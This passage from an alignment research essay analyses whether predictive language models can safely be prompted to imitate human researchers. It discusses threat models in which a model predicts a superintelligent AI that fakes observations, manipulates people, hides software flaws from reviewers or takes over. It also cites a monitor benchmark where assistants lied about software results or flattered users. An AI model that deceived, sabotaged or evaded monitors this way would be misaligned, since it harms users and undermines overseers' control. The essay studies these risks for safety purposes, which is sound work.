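This reduces the danger from future AIs only to the extent that today is safer than the years ahead. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a takeover on each simulated day, and the rounds are independent, ten years of one-day rounds carry a total risk of about 0.4%. Defenders of this approach accept that some risk remains, but say it shrinks if the model has enough information about the present to assign a very low probability to a takeover being under way.

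The written record is still a decade of research produced overnight, so Hubinger and colleagues' objection applies to it. I think the best answer concedes this and separates the notes from the reply.

Even if an AI wrote the notes, the researcher may still have written the response to them, since people now read and answer AI-written text every day. This reasoning fails if the model assigns significant probability to an AI controlling everything the researcher sees and writes.

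The scheme also lets the model occasionally ask the real researcher what to do. If each simulated day has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the bound for 100 days is 10 spoiled days. Checking with the researcher every ten days splits the work into ten runs, each with a bound of 0.1, which lowers the total to 1. This assumes that the researcher corrects the accumulated notes as well as the next step, and correcting the notes could take a long time after years of simulated work.

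No one has done research this way, although some people with severe memory loss rely on written notes. To create some precedent, volunteers could work on a problem in relays, each starting with only the previous person's notes. Researchers could use their records to measure how quickly people drift under these conditions and compare that with the model's chain.

A related scheme, imitative amplification, trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. The person divides a question into parts, the model answers them, and the combined answer becomes training data. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about training a predictor on its own outputs, but they partly defend it on the grounds that predicting the result of the whole procedure should be no worse than carrying it out.

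The defence depends on the model predicting only that result. If it predicts a harmful superintelligence at any stage, later models predicting the outcome will have to include that AI's influence. The procedure could also have several self-consistent results. In theory there is only one if every part is strictly easier than the question it came from, but people may not always divide questions this way. The early models' guesses could then determine which result the later ones reach.

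## Whether the predictor's own competence is the limit

The model has to do the writing, whoever the prompt names as the author. A model that can't do superhuman mathematics can't write a superhuman mathematician's next proof, so its own competence may limit how useful and how dangerous unprecedented prompts can be.

This limit could arise in three ways. The training task might reward nothing beyond human ability. The task might reward greater ability that the model has not learned. Or the model might have the ability but the prompt fails to bring it out, as when Karvonen's chess network, given a random opening, played worse than it could.

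### What the training task rewards

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can require more than human ability. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. To write a line, someone might pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put the result, 8,633, first. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 and must factor it to predict 89 with confidence. If each prime had 500 digits, a computer could still write the line almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the primes from their product.

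More ordinary text has the same property. A news story reports events perhaps no one could have foreseen, and the results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers learned only by doing the experiment. Authors also spend hours on text that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the same errors, though she isn't necessarily as error-prone herself.

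Yudkowsky concludes that the task is harder than being a human. The researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that prediction has no human-level cap, but objects to the comparison because human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. What a system learns depends on its design and resources, and an impossible task can teach it very little. People try to predict lottery numbers, for example, without getting any better at it.

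Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky. He described a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but winning a third of the games would not be impressive.

One reader asked what would happen if developers trained a model only on human chess games. It would learn to predict how a champion plays, and a chess engine, which is built to win, would easily beat it. A second reader replied that if the game records named the winner before listing the moves, a user could write that White wins and get superhuman play from a good enough predictor.

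The gain could be small, though, because conditioning on success only slightly favours a move that is slightly better. The prompt also makes the opponent more likely to blunder, which does not improve White's own play. Conditioning would have a larger effect in positions where only one move has a real chance of winning, provided some humans had found it.

So the task leaves room for superhuman skill, but that doesn't tell us whether any particular model has acquired it.

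### Thinking to predict people, or thinking as people do

Christiano agreed that a sufficiently good predictor would become much smarter than a human. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. In the first case, the model works something out for itself and uses the answer to predict the text. In the second, it copies the steps of human reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them.

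Christiano suggested comparing a request that asks the model directly how a news story will turn out with one that asks it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the story. If the second gives better answers, some of the model's ability depends on imitating human thought. He expected each request to do better in some respects. A model has picked up a lot of background knowledge about news stories that people lack, but human reasoning steps seemed to him the most useful thing to imitate for most work.

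The answer matters when a prompt names a superhuman author. A model that reasons by copying people has no steps to copy beyond the best human work, but one that works things out to predict people may already have abilities that no writer of its training text had, and a suitable prompt might bring them out. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit guessed that models of GPT-4's generation had learned in both ways.

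### Scoring a step and finding it

A model can predict a smarter author's text fairly well without being able to do the author's work. Suppose a proof depends on choosing the one useful lemma out of a thousand plausible ones. A model that can't identify the useful one assigns each a probability of 0.1%, so its log loss on the right lemma is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the proof has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1 nat, this failure accounts for less than 1% of the total. The model may predict everything else well, including the notation and the usual order of presentation.

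The same model almost always fails when it has to write the proof, even though its prediction loss is small. It picks the right lemma once in a thousand attempts, and the other 999 proofs read much the same but don't work.

Hashes are another example from the discussion. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string, and no known method recovers an unpredictable text from that string. A person can easily post a hash followed by its text by writing the text first, computing its hash and pasting that above it. A model has to write the hash first. It can't predict the hash's characters, so it learns to give every possible character equal probability. When sampled, it writes a random string and then some unrelated text.

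A program could produce convincing pairs of texts and hashes by secretly choosing each text and calculating its hash before writing either. One commenter pointed out that training would select against this strategy. The chosen text would almost never match the one in the training document, so the program would give the document's actual hash almost no probability. A second commenter noted an exception for texts that are easy to guess.

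A scientific abstract has something in common with this extreme case. Researchers usually find a proof before writing the abstract that announces it, while a model writing from top to bottom has to state the result first. When the prompt calls for a result that nobody has proved, the model can continue plausibly for a paragraph before it needs any mathematics.

Checking can partly compensate for this. A user who sampled 3,000 proofs and ran each through a proof checker would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the right lemma. The ability was available in a sense, though the user couldn't rely on any single reply to show it.

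*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) uses a related distinction when training one model on another's guidance. It draws eight answers per problem from each model. The paper calls the difference a knowledge gap if the weaker model never succeeds and the stronger one sometimes does, and a precision gap if the weaker model succeeds but less often. Eight attempts are enough to sort training problems, but not to establish that an ability is missing. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of failing all eight.

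### Weaker models trained on stronger ones

Nobody can compare a model's imitation of a superhuman author with writing by a real one, but researchers can train a weaker model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher, which is called distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

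On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students were no more accurate than before, and sometimes less. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best student gave an overview and a tidy list, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

The student models learned narrow skills. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question greatly improved their accuracy on that type. For general ability, starting with a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues used roughly a thousandth as much data as pretraining does, so their result shows the limits of training on a modest amount of imitation data. The models they tested are also old.

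In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) gave students much more information by training them on the teacher's probability for every possible next token. They used models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of data. Better teachers helped up to a point, after which improving the teacher further made the student worse. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, so stronger teachers were harder to imitate. The researchers attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both the size of the network and how well training can find a good solution.

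In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained student models on written solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores on five benchmarks. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students. The small teacher had 3 billion parameters and the large one had 72 billion. Two other teachers had 32 billion parameters each, and one supplied the short reasoning and the other the long reasoning.

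| Student's parameters | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and shorter reasoning, and the largest with the stronger teacher and longer reasoning. The tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". A small model can apparently learn to write "wait" where a strong reasoner would, without learning to notice the mistake that made the reasoner stop.

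Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, added the students' scores from before distillation to these comparisons and found that most students had become worse. The comparisons therefore mostly show which training did less damage. Kajitsuka et al. then ran tests on tasks where students had more to learn. In the comparison of large and small teachers, 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation worked still showed signs of a capacity gap. In the comparison of long and short reasoning, only 2 of 10 did.

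When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. This advantage came mainly from having more solutions to train on, because the researchers kept only correct ones and the more accurate teacher produced more of them. A prompt that only names a superhuman author doesn't give this advantage, because it provides no solutions.

Strength alone is a poor guide to how useful a teacher is. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers had almost the same accuracy, but one had learned to reason more concisely. Guidance from the concise teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because it left out steps the student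 needed. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) addresses such problems by retraining the teacher to write more like the student, which isn't possible when the teacher is an author who doesn't exist.

All these students had examples of the stronger author's work, but a model prompted for a superhuman proof has none, so it seems even more likely to copy such an author's style without the substance. The tests of expert personas also suggested this. However, Busbridge and colleagues found that some students outperformed their teachers, so a demonstrator's ability isn't a strict upper limit on the imitator's.

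### Doing better than every demonstrator

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with human demonstrators. They trained three chess models on online games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record and received no information about which moves were good.

How well the models played depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, a program samples from the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the program almost always plays the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500.

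The improvement works like a vote. Suppose three players each face four positions that have one right move.

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Sampling from all three | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right 67% of the time | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right 67% of the time | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right 67% of the time | Right |
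| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Always wrong | Wrong |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

A model that perfectly imitates the group and samples normally scores 50%, the same as its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues prove that when demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, such a model's expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's. Always choosing the most popular move raises the score to 75% because the players make different mistakes in the first three positions.

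The vote doesn't help in position 4, where nobody finds the right move. It would also fail if most players fell into the same trap, even if some saw the right move. This may explain the third chess model. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied in the positions that occurred often enough to measure.

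Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

These results weaken the ceiling argument's claim about capability, even for ordinary contexts. Many people might play each of the low-temperature model's moves, but none of them play whole games as well as it does. It also no longer imitates people faithfully, because real players make mistakes. If the context calls for a proof by a superhuman mathematician, voting could at best produce the work of good mathematicians with their individual slips removed.

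In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways to beat every demonstrator. They had simulated experts write about a world of fictional people and places, so they knew which facts each expert had right. They first confirmed the effect of voting. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, a GPT-2 model was over 80% accurate when it always chose the most likely answer, but stayed close to 20% when it sampled normally.

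A model can also benefit when experts mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, for an average of 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples normally is right 84% of the time in both fields, which is higher than either expert's average and requires no voting. This may be the most obvious way language models exceed individual people, since nobody is an expert in everything the training text covers.

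The remaining way is to combine knowledge. One expert may know who employs a certain person, and another may know where that employer is based. Neither can say which city the person works in, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model biased towards simple rules could learn to combine facts like this instead of memorising every combination. Some scientific discoveries may need only such a combination, but those that need a new idea are harder to explain this way.

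### Reasoning in steps

A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so some problems are too hard for it to solve in one step. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add the two results to get 47 × 86 = 4,042. Written steps let a model use more computation and store intermediate results in its context. They also let it use methods that people wrote out in its training data, which is the kind of thinking Christiano expected to matter most.

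The model's ability depends on how much it can write, as well as on its weights. A model that can't give a proof immediately may find one after writing several pages, including failed attempts. The prompt has to allow for this, because published proofs rarely include failed attempts. A faithful imitation of a published proof would start with the finished argument and leave the model no room to look for it.

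More writing doesn't always help, and *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two reasons why small models fail even with plenty of room to reason. They may be worse at abandoning an unproductive approach, or they may lack information that they can't recover by thinking. Missing information of this kind would be a firmer limit. Someone who has never seen a theorem might rediscover it, but no one can work out the result of an unperformed experiment by thinking longer, unless existing knowledge already implies it.

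The strongest AI systems of 2026 can solve mathematics problems that only a few specialists can solve. That alone doesn't refute the ceiling argument, because the training text includes the work of those specialists, and a perfect imitator of them could solve the same problems.

Developers have also trained these systems further with reinforcement learning, so they are not pure imitators. This training could make an existing ability more reliable, or build one that no amount of imitation would have produced. In the lemma example, rewarding correct proofs could raise the right lemma's probability from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The finished model would look much more capable than its base model, even though the base model could already find the lemma.

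To separate these explanations, researchers could test a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on problems published after the base model's training data ended, drawing thousands of attempts at each problem and checking them automatically. If the reinforcement-trained version solved problems that the base model never did, that would suggest the later training had added something, although the base model might still solve them with more attempts. For now, frontier systems show that language models can reach superhuman performance, but not how much of it a prompt could get from an imitator.

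### What limited competence protects against

A model's limited competence protects people from anything that requires more ability than the model has. If taking over the world would require plans that no human could devise, a model that can't devise them can't write them down, even if it correctly infers that a superintelligent AI wrote its prompt. Its output would resemble the takeover stories that Cohen and Hutter consider harmless.

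The predictor's limited competence gives less protection when harm requires only ordinary skill. A harmful author's aims may be much easier to imitate than its abilities. Suppose a superhuman AI would hide software flaws that no reviewer could find. A less competent imitation might hide flaws that reviewers catch nine times out of ten. If it tried this in 10 out of 1,000 software changes, about one flaw would still get through.

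Limited competence may also reduce the benefit more than the danger. Writing a correct solution to an unsolved problem is usually harder than writing a wrong one that convinces a reader, and Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models could impress raters without becoming more accurate. A user who asks for superhuman safety research might therefore get a confident plan that doesn't work. If people relied on it, the plan could do serious damage even if the model had predicted a well-meaning author.

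The limit also moves, since a larger model, longer reasoning or a program that checks thousands of replies could turn a failed imitation into a successful one. A prompt that produces harmless nonsense today may produce competent work with next year's model. Asking only for work within the model's ability reduces the risk of being misled by failed attempts, but it doesn't ensure that the author the model predicts is human or means well.

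## Rules that keep prompts within human precedent

Users can restrict their prompts, and developers can restrict the training data, to make the model more likely to predict a human author. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several such rules. Each should make the model less likely to predict text from a harmful AI, but each also rules out some of the work the model could do.

### Ordinary people in the present

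The strictest rule allows only prompts about present-day people in ordinary situations. A user could ask for a review of a draft paper or a plan for an experiment, but not for a paper from 2050 or a superhuman proof. The training text contains many contexts like these, so the model's average accuracy is some evidence of how well it will handle them. A routine review is also less likely than a breakthrough to have been written by an AI.

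One drawback is that the rule excludes an honest chatbot. A model that predicts a helpful human will answer that it is human when asked, which is false even though it predicts the human correctly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model predict a person who pretends to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers as if an AI had given them. They concede that either prompt might be strange enough to make the model predict a real AI.

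A series of ordinary prompts can also create a strange situation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by simulating interviews with Bill Gates. Each question might seem normal in a real interview, but from the questions together, the simulated Gates might work out that his answers are being used to run a company and that he is probably in a simulation. It is unclear how he would react.

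### The near future and the past

A looser rule allows forecasts, but only a short way ahead. If the model assigns a 2% chance to an AI takeover each year, a forecast for 20 years ahead has about a 33% chance of describing a world after a takeover, compared with about 10% for a forecast five years ahead.

Five years of research could still be very useful. The prompt could say that researchers spent more of that time on a problem the user considers important, which is a mild change. The user could also ask for a retrospective article in which a researcher explains what the field should have worked on.

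The rule's main drawback is that it limits how long a predicted project can run. Users may then be tempted to ask for more progress in less time, which defeats the rule's purpose because a sudden breakthrough suggests an AI author.

Another rule is to train the model only on older text and ask it only about the time between the end of that text and the present. The model then gives superintelligent AI the probability that seemed right at the earlier date, which should be much lower than today's. This also helps with self-fulfilling forecasts, because a prediction about last year can't change what happened.

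But a model trained only on text from before a cut-off date loses everything people have written since. The largest model trained on text from before 1931 could write only one-line programs. A later cut-off would leave much more text, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest building datasets now that will still be large enough to train future models.

Developers could instead use all available text and have users ask about a past that went differently, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. Text up to 2022 contains plenty of evidence that no such war happened, so a model trained on it might treat the prompt as fiction or infer that an AI had manipulated the past. The model might also stay too close to real history. If asked about a world without an industrial revolution, for example, it might still mention aeroplanes because they appear so often in its training text.

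Even a model trained only on old text has some evidence about the present, namely its own existence. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that uses this evidence might predict only histories that lead to its own creation. Its predictions would then describe a world containing a powerful predictor, which is one of the things the rule was supposed to avoid.

### Removing text that AIs wrote

Developers can also remove AI-written text from the training data while keeping what people wrote about AI. The model would still learn that AIs exist, but Hubinger and colleagues hope it would also learn that AI-written text never appears in its data, and so never predict any. This rule keeps recent text that developers know people wrote, so it discards less text than an early cut-off.

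However, the filter has to be extremely reliable. Suppose AIs wrote 20% of the articles on some topic, and a filter removes 99% of those without removing any human ones. AIs would still have written about one in 400 of the remaining articles. An ordinary article would be much less likely to be by an AI, but the model could still learn that some AI text gets through. The filter would also tend to miss the AI articles that most resemble human writing, and training on those could teach the model that AIs write like people.

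Developers could label the AI-written documents they find instead of deleting them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such labels might reveal when a model is predicting another model.

Even a perfect filter for AI-written text might not be enough, because a superintelligent AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass. Hubinger and colleagues call this perhaps the most serious objection. They add that nobody understands how to control what a model learns about how its data were collected.

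### Worlds where advanced AI is unlikely

A prompt can describe events that would slow AI development, such as a disaster at chip factories, a solar flare or a collapse in investment. The events don't have to be desirable. Hubinger and colleagues even consider an all-out nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The survivors could work for a long time without anyone building a powerful AI. They might be unable to use their results, but the user only needs them to write the results down.

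A milder prompt might describe a US ban on exporting chip designs. New factories would take a few years to build, which would give the predicted researchers a little more time. A more ambitious prompt could describe a society that has decided against AI, perhaps because a new religion values only human work. Such a large change might suggest that an AI was influencing people. The prompt would therefore have to make AI unlikely first, for example with a chip shortage, and then introduce the social change gradually.

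In case the model predicts an AI anyway, Hubinger and colleagues would also state in the prompt that developers use a relatively safe method, as in the earlier proposal for choosing which AI the model predicts.

The drawback of all these descriptions is that they make the prompt less probable. A war or a chip shortage can reduce the chance that someone builds a harmful AI later, but one could already exist and be faking the evidence.

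### How improbable a prompt can be

Let $a$ be the probability the model gives to an AI that already exists and can fake any observation. Let $c$ be the probability that the events in the prompt would happen without such an AI. If the AI would certainly fake whatever the user asks for, its share after the model reads the prompt is

$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)c}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $a$ is one in 10,000 and a user wants five years of research. With no conditions in the prompt, the model assigns a 10% chance to someone building a harmful AI during those years. The user adds independent safety conditions, each of which has a 1 in 50 chance of happening and cuts that risk to a fifth of what it was.

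| Safety conditions | Chance of happening without an AI | An AI already exists and faked them | Otherwise, an AI appears within five years | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1 in 50 | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Two | 1 in 2,500 | 20% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Three | 1 in 125,000 | 93% | 0.08% | 93% |

The first condition makes the prompt four times safer, but adding the second makes it twice as risky as a prompt with no conditions. Each condition works as intended against a future AI, but also makes an existing AI 50 times as likely relative to an ordinary explanation. In Wentworth's units, each condition adds about 5.6 bits of evidence for an existing AI, and the two explanations become equally likely after about 13 bits.

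The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. If a war would almost certainly cause a chip shortage, adding the shortage to a prompt that already mentions the war barely lowers the prompt's probability. A broad description is usually better than a detailed one. "A serious chip shortage" is more probable than a shortage with a particular cause in a particular month, and it may slow AI development just as much.

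The model might also assign a low probability to the AI knowing what the user will ask for. If it gives the AI only a 1 in 10 chance of faking the right observations, the 93% in the last row falls to 56%. Users might try to exploit this by choosing their conditions at random. Suppose four different events would each help, at most one can happen, and each has a 1 in 8 chance. If the user picks one at random, an AI that has to guess which would be right a quarter of the time, so the prompt only doubles the odds of an AI relative to an ordinary explanation, instead of multiplying them by eight. But in this example the random choice achieves no more than a vaguer prompt saying that one of the four events happened, which has a 1 in 2 chance and also doubles the odds.

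The relevant probability is the model's, which may differ from the user's estimate. A model with a better understanding of international politics might assign nuclear war a far lower probability than people do, so a prompt that mentions one could be more dangerous than it looks. Users can check the model's probability for a future event before including it in a prompt, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would be harder for events in an alternative present. They also warn that when people act on a model's advice in unusual ways, they give later models evidence that an AI is manipulating the world, which limits how improbable later prompts can safely be.

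The possibility of a simulation sets a similar limit. A model might assign some probability to its training data having come from a simulated world whose operators can change anything, and an improbable prompt would raise that probability. Asking only about the past doesn't help, because the past could be simulated too. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt can solve this problem. They would prefer a model that treats its data as coming from the physical world, and think researchers would probably have to examine the model's internal workings to be confident that it does.

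### Many short tasks

Splitting the work into separate prompts makes each prompt more probable. Suppose a problem has three parts, and people have a 1 in 50 chance of solving each part this year. If the chance that an AI already exists is the same 1 in 10,000, a prompt saying that people solved all three parts has a 93% chance of leading the model to predict the AI. Three separate prompts, each about one part, have a combined chance of 1.5%.

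This only works for problems that people can divide into parts. Feeding one answer into the next prompt would make the prompt improbable again, as in the earlier example of years of research appearing overnight. A model could help find a good division or suggest what to ask it next. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking for this kind of help a better starting point than asking for the whole solution, because people are more likely to make progress on how to use predictive models than to solve alignment outright. But the predicted researchers might conclude that there is no safe way to get what the user wants. If developers learned this only after building the model, they could have wasted any lead over less careful competitors.

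Risk accumulates over repeated samples, which also limits how many runs a user can safely make. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of predicting a harmful AI, a user can expect to see one in about $1/p$ runs. At 0.5% per run, that is 200 runs, and keeping the total risk below 5% would mean stopping after 10. Reducing the risk per run to 0.01% would allow about 500 runs.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing many similar runs and accepting the majority answer, so that a single AI-written reply would be outvoted. This would not help if even one such reply could cause harm, for example by attacking the computers running the model.

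### Asking for less

The simplest rule is to ask for no more than a capable human could produce. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit "max human", the best work that any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They think careful prompting fails beyond that limit because the model will almost certainly predict what an AI would write.

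They also advise against asking for more than the model can do, even below that limit, because such a request makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. They call the point where a request matches the model's best ability the "capability elicitation frontier". Their diagram shows three stages as models improve. At first, models are too weak to do anything dangerous, so any prompt is safe. Later, models have dangerous abilities that careful prompts may still bring out safely. Eventually, no known method is safe. The other rules try to extend the middle stage from what a typical person could do up to "max human".

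To find the frontier, users could write a list of increasingly improbable prompts, test them in order and stop when the results no longer improve. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems when the prompt names a typical researcher, 70% when it names a leading one and 70% when it names the best research group in history. The user should choose the leading researcher, but learns this only by running the third prompt, which is past the frontier. Small steps between prompts reduce the risk of going far past it, though the user still needs problems with checkable answers.

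Score labels like those used in return conditioning would let users choose a level more precisely. Hubinger and colleagues also see a danger in them, because a careless user could just as easily enter a score far above any in the data.

### What human-level work is worth

Prompts with strict human precedent are useful even though they only get work that people could already do, because people often don't have the time or money to do it. Suppose a research field has 1,000 papers that need a careful review, and each review takes two days. One person would need about eight years. A model could write the reviews in parallel, perhaps in an afternoon, and every prompt would describe a task that people do all the time. If each run had a one in a million chance of predicting a harmful AI, the total risk that at least one run would do so would be about 0.1%.

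Hubinger and colleagues also propose having the model imitate a researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. They think researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long series of good days could help a lot with designing experiments, writing code and criticising arguments.

Predicting an unlikely success may sometimes be better than waiting for it. If people have a 1 in 50 chance of solving a problem next year, waiting works 2% of the time. With the earlier 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI already exists, a prompt saying that people solved the problem has a 99.5% chance of leading the model to predict the people who did. If the chance that an AI already exists were 50%, prompting would be no better than waiting, and failure could be much worse. The comparison also assumes that the model is competent enough to write the solution.

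Human-level work at this scale is itself unprecedented, so the results may be unusual even if the rules keep each prompt ordinary. A thousand human reviewers would make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of one predicted reviewer might all miss the same thing. If software picks the best of a thousand replies, it also adds as much as 6.9 nats of the selection pressure discussed earlier.

It is also unclear whether human-level work would be enough. Hubinger and colleagues hope it would help researchers make the next, more capable models safe, but they don't claim that careful prompting would work for those models. As models improve, the rules forbid more of what the models can do. Other developers may ignore the rules, and a single careless person can break them by asking about their great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire.

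### Designs with built-in limits

Some researchers want to build such limits into the system instead of relying on users to follow rules. In *Cognitive Emulation*, the AI company Conjecture proposes systems that reason as people do and stay within roughly human ability. A chess program of this kind would play well for the same reasons people do. Developers would minimize the computation they don't understand and keep track of where they use it. As a test, replacing the humans in any scheme with these systems should not greatly change how the scheme works.

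Conjecture withheld most of the technical details and said its approach would be a slower way to build general AI. Later accounts focus more on how people would use the systems than on how to enforce a human limit. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, describe the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. They want AI to carry out instructions that someone could write down and give to an intern. They also want developers to test AI systems part by part, as they can with ordinary software. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly. These restrictions should make strange contexts rarer, but none of the three accounts gives a way to measure human precedent or a rule for which prompts to refuse.

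The original proposal says people have plenty of experience building safe and beneficial systems with human abilities. One reader disputed that this familiarity makes human-level systems safe, arguing that people don't even know how to build companies whose leaders behave responsibly and citing the race to develop AI as an example.

Scientist AI is designed not to imitate people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain observations and a program that uses those theories to estimate probabilities. In the more detailed design that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. Its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world.

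The predictor's training data separate claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data record a company's statement that its product is safe only as evidence that the company said so. The predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. This addresses the main weakness of observation conditionals, because a user could ask whether a proof is correct, not just how a page with a purported proof would continue. In principle, a user could also ask how likely it is that an AI faked a set of observations and get the 20% from the earlier table as an answer, without risking a sample from that AI.

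The design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is one in 10,000 if the system doesn't answer and one in 1,000 if it does. Answering would raise the log odds by about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

Bengio and colleagues set requirements for separating claims from facts, but don't provide a finished method. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. The proof doesn't cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The design also doesn't limit questions to situations with human precedent, so a user could still ask about a world that the data barely cover.

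## Detecting unprecedented contexts and deferring to humans

Enforcing a rule that limits prompts to situations with human precedent requires recognising the prompts that break it. Software can't do this by checking whether a prompt appears in the training text, because almost no long text does. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, 334 billion tokens of training text, for strings from more recent human writing. The Pile lacked only 5% of the two-token strings, but 98% of the ten-token strings and practically all of the 100-token strings.

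Exact matching can also make a text look more familiar than it should. One 64-token passage from a software licence appears 45,000 times in the Pile, and a model trained on the Pile reproduced it. A program credited to a superhuman author could open with the same licence, and exact matching would find many copies of that opening even though no human had written in that context.

A better measure would recognise a complaint to a new phone company as similar to older complaints. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) moves in this direction by comparing the meaning of a model's output with the whole pretraining collection. But a paper dated 2050 may also be close in meaning to papers from 2025. Whether a context has human precedent depends on the author's situation, which may change only a date or byline in the text.

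### The probability of the text

The simplest detector uses the model's own probabilities. For a text of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to estimate how well the training data represent a statement. High perplexity means that the model assigned the text low probability. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the paper finds a strong correlation between a statement's perplexity and how often short strings from it occur in those data.

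Averaging surprisal over a whole document can make an unprecedented context hard to detect. Suppose a 1,000-token paper has an average surprisal of 3 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 20.1. If changing its date to 2050 adds 10 nats in total, the perplexity rises only to 20.3. Perplexity varies much more than that among ordinary papers.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in conversations with AI assistants. Perplexity helped detect extreme flattery, which made many tokens unusual. It was much less useful when an assistant lied about whether software had worked, because the lie affected only a few tokens.

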